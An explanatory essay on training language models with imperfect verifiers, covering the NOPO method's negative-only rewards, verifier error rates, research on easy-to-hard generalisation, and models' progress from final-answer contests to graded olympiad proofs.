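A program that fails a test is certainly wrong if the test is sound, while one that passes may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, published in November, propose learning only from the failures. They measured how often verdicts were wrong for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

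| Benchmark | Check | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 21% | 91% |
| TACO | Public tests | 65% | 88% |
| ZebraLogic | Constraint checks | 73% | 35% |
| OlympiadBench | The model checks itself | 46% | 13% |

Rejections were always right for the first three and 96% right for the last.

Their method, NOPO, samples 16 answers to each task and makes the rejected ones less likely. It never directly makes an accepted answer more likely. If $c$ of $G$ answers pass, the penalty for the task is

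$$\frac{c}{G}\times\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{rejected}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$ is the same probability for a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty pushes an answer's probability down less once the model is much less likely to give that answer than the reference model is. The factor $c/G$ reduces the penalty when few answers pass. If none pass, which usually happens on the hardest tasks, the model learns nothing from the task, because rejections alone don't show what it should do instead.

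Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO, a common method that rewards accepted answers and penalises rejected ones. On average across five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 46.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO.

The advantage depends on having many attempts. These are the percentages of CodeContests problems solved at least once:

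| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |

With one attempt per problem, GRPO did far better than NOPO, even though GRPO rewarded accepted errors. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's single attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved many problems that neither GRPO nor the untrained model solved. But to benefit from this, someone has to pick the right answer out of hundreds, and NOPO is meant for situations where no complete check exists. NOPO therefore looks more useful for producing candidates that somebody will later examine than for giving a user one answer.

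NOPO also needs the check to catch a good share of failures. On OlympiadBench, where the 8-billion-parameter model caught only 9% of its own errors, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO. An undetected failure is never penalized, so such failures can become more common. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 40% are detectably wrong and 20% are undetectably wrong. If training removed all the detectable errors and increased the other two groups in proportion, the share of right answers would rise from 40% to 67%, and the share of undetectably wrong answers would rise from 20% to 33%.

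Rejections also need to be reliable. With a check like the one in the audit Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of the answers NOPO suppressed would be correct.

### Does learning carry over to cases that do not resolve?

Verifiers often fail on hard tasks, so a disproportionate share of rewarded answers are to easy ones. One AI verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. If those rates applied to the hard and easy tasks among the 1,000, 626 of the 630 correct answers to easy tasks would earn a reward, but only about 77 of the 150 correct answers to hard tasks would. Hard tasks would account for 19% of the correct answers but 11% of the rewarded ones.

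This matters less if practice on easy tasks also improves performance on hard ones, and two papers from 2024 suggest that it can. Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on easy problems could judge answers to harder ones, and that training only on easy tasks could produce better results than training on both easy and hard tasks.

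Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta$ for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 12% chance if the question is two units harder. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and training sometimes made a model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest level helped with other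 easy questions but not with the harder half. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones.

Part of the disagreement is over what "hard" means. The 2024 papers relied largely on human ratings, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues found that most such ratings had little or no correlation with difficulty for language models, so questions that are hard for people may include many that are easy for models. If so, the earlier papers overstated how far models had to generalise. But whether a question resolves often depends on whether people can check the answer, so human difficulty may be the more relevant measure here, and the 2024 results remain somewhat reassuring.

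The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simple versions of a procedure, such as planning with three steps, and tested them on longer ones, such as planning with five. Plain supervised fine-tuning was the only method that didn't improve performance on the harder versions, and GRPO improved it most. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, transfer was close to zero or negative. Unresolved tasks may differ from resolved ones in form as well as difficulty.

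Even where easy training data works, harder data may work better. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Benjamin Pikus and colleagues in which GRPO training on the hardest examples worked better than training on all of them. If that result holds widely, a developer who trains only on tasks that are easy to check is missing some of the most useful ones.

All of these experiments test models on hard questions that have an answer key, so they can show that learning extends from easy resolvable tasks to hard resolvable ones. A benchmark can't directly test whether it also extends to tasks that nobody can check.

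Mathematics offers a partial test because, for years, final answers were much easier to check than written proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading models on the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Models like these had scored impressively on contests that mark only the final answer, but the paper found that they were substantially limited in their ability to write rigorous proofs. Training that rewarded right answers regardless of the argument behind them would be expected to produce this result.

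In July 2025, four months after the paper appeared, Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where judges mark the whole proof. So models' poor performance on work that a reward didn't cover was a bad predictor of what they would soon be able to do.

But this progress doesn't show that skill at final answers carried over to proofs by itself, because developers could also start rewarding proofs directly. That requires a reliable way to grade them, which is the subject of *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). Later work, such as *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), is about the quality of correct proofs. A reward that checks only whether a proof is valid is the same for every valid proof, however good it is.
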